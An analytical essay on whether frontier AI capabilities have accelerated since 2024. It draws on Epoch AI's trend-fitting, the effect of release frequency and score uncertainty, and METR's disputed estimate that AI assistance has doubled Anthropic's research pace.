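On mathematics and programming tests, the best AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did in the two years before. A typical release now brings a smaller gain than a yearly release used to, but the more frequent releases add up to more progress per year.

### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a speed-up in four measures of what models can do. The first two are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's 50% time horizon, plotted on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts the same. The third combines several mathematics tests, from school competitions to FrontierMath. The fourth is WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

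They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first result.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted once to reasoning models and once to the rest | Reasoning models can start higher, improve faster, or both |
| Line with at most one bend | | One change of pace, or none |
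| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising pace, with p setting how steeply |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A pace that grows without limit as a certain date approaches |

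A close fit to past scores is weak evidence for a flexible curve, because such a curve can usually fit them at least as closely as a straight line. The researchers therefore compared how well each curve predicted later scores. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, they fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors in its predictions for the next six months. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the check. They also left out single models or short stretches of data to see whether this changed which curve performed best.

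Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall across the index, the time horizon and the mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several of the curves that bend upward fit about as well. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore much firmer than the evidence for its exact size or shape. The shape matters for forecasts because progress has been steady since 2024 if the two lines are right, but is still speeding up if the exponential curve is right.

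On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where reasoning RL works best. WeirdML also tests programming, so the speed-up may not extend even to all kinds of code. Few benchmarks for other kinds of work cover enough years of models to repeat the analysis.

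The two lines also don't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning, because within the same few months developers increased its use, had models write out more reasoning, and used more compute at answer time.

In a separate analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster from April 2024, and that time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. The April date is five months before o1-preview came out, which makes it harder to attribute the faster rise to reasoning models. But reasoning models may have brought a sudden jump as well as a faster pace. If the old and new trend lines have to meet, a jump makes them meet earlier. With slopes of 7 and 14 points a year, a jump of 3 points would move the meeting point about five months earlier.

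### How frequent releases can imitate faster progress

More frequent releases can make progress appear to accelerate even when its pace is constant. Suppose that a developer's research improves its models by 1 point every month. It releases one model at the start of each of the first two years, then one every three months from the start of the third. The releases score 0, 12, 24, 27, 30 and 33.

| Average score over the year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
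|---|---|---|---|
| Best model available on each day | 0 | 12 | 28.5 |
| Straight lines drawn between releases | 6 | 18 | 30 |

In the first row, the average rises by 12 points and then by 16.5. The second rise is almost 40% larger because customers spent less time waiting for improvements the developer had already made, not because the research sped up.

Interpolation removes this effect by drawing a straight line from each release to the next, as if the improvement had arrived gradually. The second row then rises by 12 points both times. Epoch AI ran its analysis with interpolated scores and in three other ways, one of which used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main conclusions held each time, so the shorter intervals don't explain the speed-up.

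### How much one release adds

The average capability gain per release is the yearly pace of improvement multiplied by the interval between releases in years. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly double the earlier pace.

| | Pace | Interval | Gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace, yearly releases | 7 points a year | 12 months | 7 points |
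| Current pace, quarterly releases | 14 points a year | 3 months | 3.5 points |
| Earlier pace, quarterly releases | 7 points a year | 3 months | 1.75 points |

The last row shows what customers would have got if developers had only split the same improvements into smaller releases. The actual gain per release is half what it was, but releases come four times as often.

OpenAI never kept to a yearly schedule, so its gain per release shrank less. At these two paces, its median interval of 237 days before September 2024 corresponds to a gain of 4.5 points, and its median interval of 77 days since then corresponds to 3 points. At the slower pace, 77 days would have brought only 1.5 points.

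These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is nearly 7 points wide and about twice the gain expected in three months. If two models each have a range of that width and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores is uncertain by nearly 5 points either way. The true change behind a measured gain of 3.5 points could then be anywhere from a slight decline to a gain of about 8.

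Epoch AI's revisions show the same problem. In its table from the end of 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 150.25, just above GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150. GPT-5.1's later score was 149.6, just below GPT-5's. Google's three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the spring of 2025 scored 144.0, 142.5 and 146.2, and their uncertainty ranges all overlap. The second version may have been worse than the first, or the dip may be noise.

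One release can still show a large gain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.8 points above the last Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out five months earlier, and their ranges do not overlap. But the index can rarely show whether an ordinary point release is better than its predecessor. Comparing models two releases apart is more informative, since two quarterly gains add up to about 7 points. A buyer with a particular job in mind should test the models on that job, because a model can improve a lot at one kind of work without gaining much on a broad index.

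The scores of older models are even less certain; GPT-4's range is 114.6 to 132.7. This uncertainty makes the earlier pace of about 7 points a year a rough figure, but it doesn't overturn the finding of a speed-up, which is based on many models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Reasoning models can explain why progress sped up in 2024, when AI was of little use for research. In late 2025 Anthropic's models began to improve faster too, and METR thinks that AI-assisted research is now the main reason.

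The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

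The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

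Epoch AI's public index supports roughly a doubling in the rate of improvement. Anthropic's best score rose by about 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 12.5 points a year. A comment in Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5.2 as 173. That is almost 27 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, a rise that took a little over 13 months, or 24 points a year.

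The timing of the change is less clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models make that harder to believe. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

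A pseudonymous LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, which fits the data about as well as METR's single change of slope (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). A jump could come from a larger base model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus, so the boost from the extra size might not last. Even so, in dprkay's version the pace after the jump is 1.63 times the pace before it.

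### Why METR credits AI

METR's estimate of what caused the speed-up is much harder to check than its estimate of the pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

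Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for a doubling caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed that threshold.

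If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Training compute contributes part of the yearly progress, and it did not speed up. Better methods must therefore arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' effort and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

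pace of better methods ∝ √(effort × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the effort must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure, but this agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found little evidence in it, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work. The tenfold figure also follows from assuming that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be used as evidence that AI caused it.

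### One doubling for each developer

nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause for Anthropic's speed-up. When OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, coding agents were too weak for anyone to give them the credit, and most people credited reasoning RL. Anthropic's progress did not double then. It doubled once, about a year later, and the change looked much the same. Perhaps large-scale reasoning RL just reached Anthropic later.

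Epoch AI's scores fit that pattern. The figures below use only the first and last model of each period, so they are rough.

| Developer | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o (Mar 2022 to May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview to GPT-5.2 (Sep 2024 to Dec 2025) | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus (Jul 2023 to Feb 2024) | 11.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 (Feb 2024 to Sep 2025) | 12.5 |
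| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2 (Sep 2025 to Nov 2026) | 24 |

OpenAI's pace changed in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. By these figures, OpenAI's pace tripled rather than doubled, but the scores for its early models are too uncertain to give that difference much weight.

nostalgebraist points out that the best available model is not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if the two speed-ups had separate causes and both applied to the whole industry. The best score rose by 19 points in the 14 months from o1-preview to Gemini 3 Pro, and by another 19 in just under 12 months from there to Fable 5.2. The pace therefore rose by about a quarter, much less than a second doubling. nostalgebraist's account can also explain this smaller increase, because Anthropic was improving faster than OpenAI before either sped up.

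The weak point in nostalgebraist's argument is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points more than the model Anthropic had released four months earlier, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 together added only about 2 points by August. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have used only a modest amount of reasoning RL at first and greatly increased it months later. That is possible, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how much RL those models received.

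METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the old rate. However, METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it could have noticed such a shift. Its judgment that AI is the main cause therefore deserves some weight, even though outsiders can't check it.

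METR agrees that something other than AI helped start the speed-up in late 2025, and reinforcement learning may be part of that. The two sides disagree about what has kept Anthropic's progress fast since then. Anthropic's own researchers also disagree. According to dprkay, METR's report quotes eleven of them. Two call hiring the biggest factor or one of the biggest, and another favours a non-AI factor that is redacted in the report.

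### What OpenAI's data add

OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that they were writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI described these findings as consistent with a real acceleration of research, but expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either coding speed or the number of experiments. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

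OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads it as evidence against METR's conclusion. According to Grendel1209, researchers' use of coding agents had risen about 900% since July and code per person about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a company with models nearly as good should show a similar effect.

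The code figures are weak evidence about research either way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the same eightfold rise in code per engineer and says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The flat number of experiments is more interesting, but it could mean either that agents add little to research or that computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run. In the second case, AI could still help by designing better experiments, which the count wouldn't measure.

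OpenAI also measured how well agents do parts of its researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs OpenAI's models. An agent that watches a training run overnight can save days by catching a fault early, but agents cannot yet replace the engineers who build the underlying systems.

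*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same report to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. For September, benchmark trends implied that the best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's estimate for its internal work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. From June to October, that estimate also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

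Some of that gap may be misleading, because the internal work can include tasks that no one could complete. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. But AECI consists of benchmarks too, so a doubling in AECI scores could correspond to a much smaller change in how useful the models are to researchers. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for that reason. In METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

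### How to tell the two causes apart

The most direct evidence would be a record of how much reinforcement learning each Anthropic model received, which Anthropic has but has not published. A steep rise just before October 2025, followed by slower growth, would support nostalgebraist's explanation. Steady growth throughout would make METR's more likely.

If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should speed up again as its own agents improve. It had not done so by spring 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 3.2 points above GPT-5.2 after 84 days, or 14 points a year, the same rate as before. But agents were only starting to become widely useful then. A later speed-up would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's pretraining improved in the same year, and gw attributes that improvement to the end of a two-year failure rather than to AI.

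A developer with weaker agents would make a cleaner comparison. If it greatly increased its reinforcement learning (RL) and its progress doubled, AI assistance could not be the reason. Google may come close to this test because it had used less RL than its rivals up to early 2026, although its researchers now have good agents too.

Anthropic's future pace will also help distinguish between these explanations. After OpenAI's own speed-up, its progress followed a fairly straight line, and nostalgebraist's account predicts the same for Anthropic. If AI is causing the speed-up, each better model should make the next one easier to build, so the pace should keep rising unless something else holds it back. dprkay already suspects that it is rising, and puts the speed-up at a factor of about 1.5 for much of 2026, reaching 2 only recently. But a few months of scores with wide margins of error are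 not enough to distinguish steady progress from gradual acceleration.

Anthropic's progress had not slowed by the end of the year. An unreleased model from November scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A commenter on Lifland's post estimates the recent pace at about 2 points a month, but warns that Anthropic may have changed how it weights the tests.

### AI assistance and release intervals

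AI assistance came too late to explain why release intervals first shortened. OpenAI's median interval had already fallen from 237 days to 113 for its first five releases from September 2024 on, when agents could do little research. AI assistance may have contributed to the later fall to 66 days, which began with the releases of December 2025. The timing is consistent with that, and faster help with code and failed training runs would save time in every round of post-training. But agents cannot remove the wait for long rollouts, and a company still has to test each model before release.

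A developer whose research speeds up can release models more often or make each release better. Anthropic seems to have done some of both. Its Opus models came out 93 days apart on average from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and about 60 days apart from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, while the yearly gain in capability roughly doubled.

At 12.5 points a year, a 93-day interval yields a gain of about 3 points, and at 24 points a year, a 60-day interval yields about 4. The faster rate is based on Anthropic's best models, including Fable, not just Opus, but dprkay's trend line for recent Opus models is even steeper. Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026 therefore came more often than before, and each was a larger step on average.
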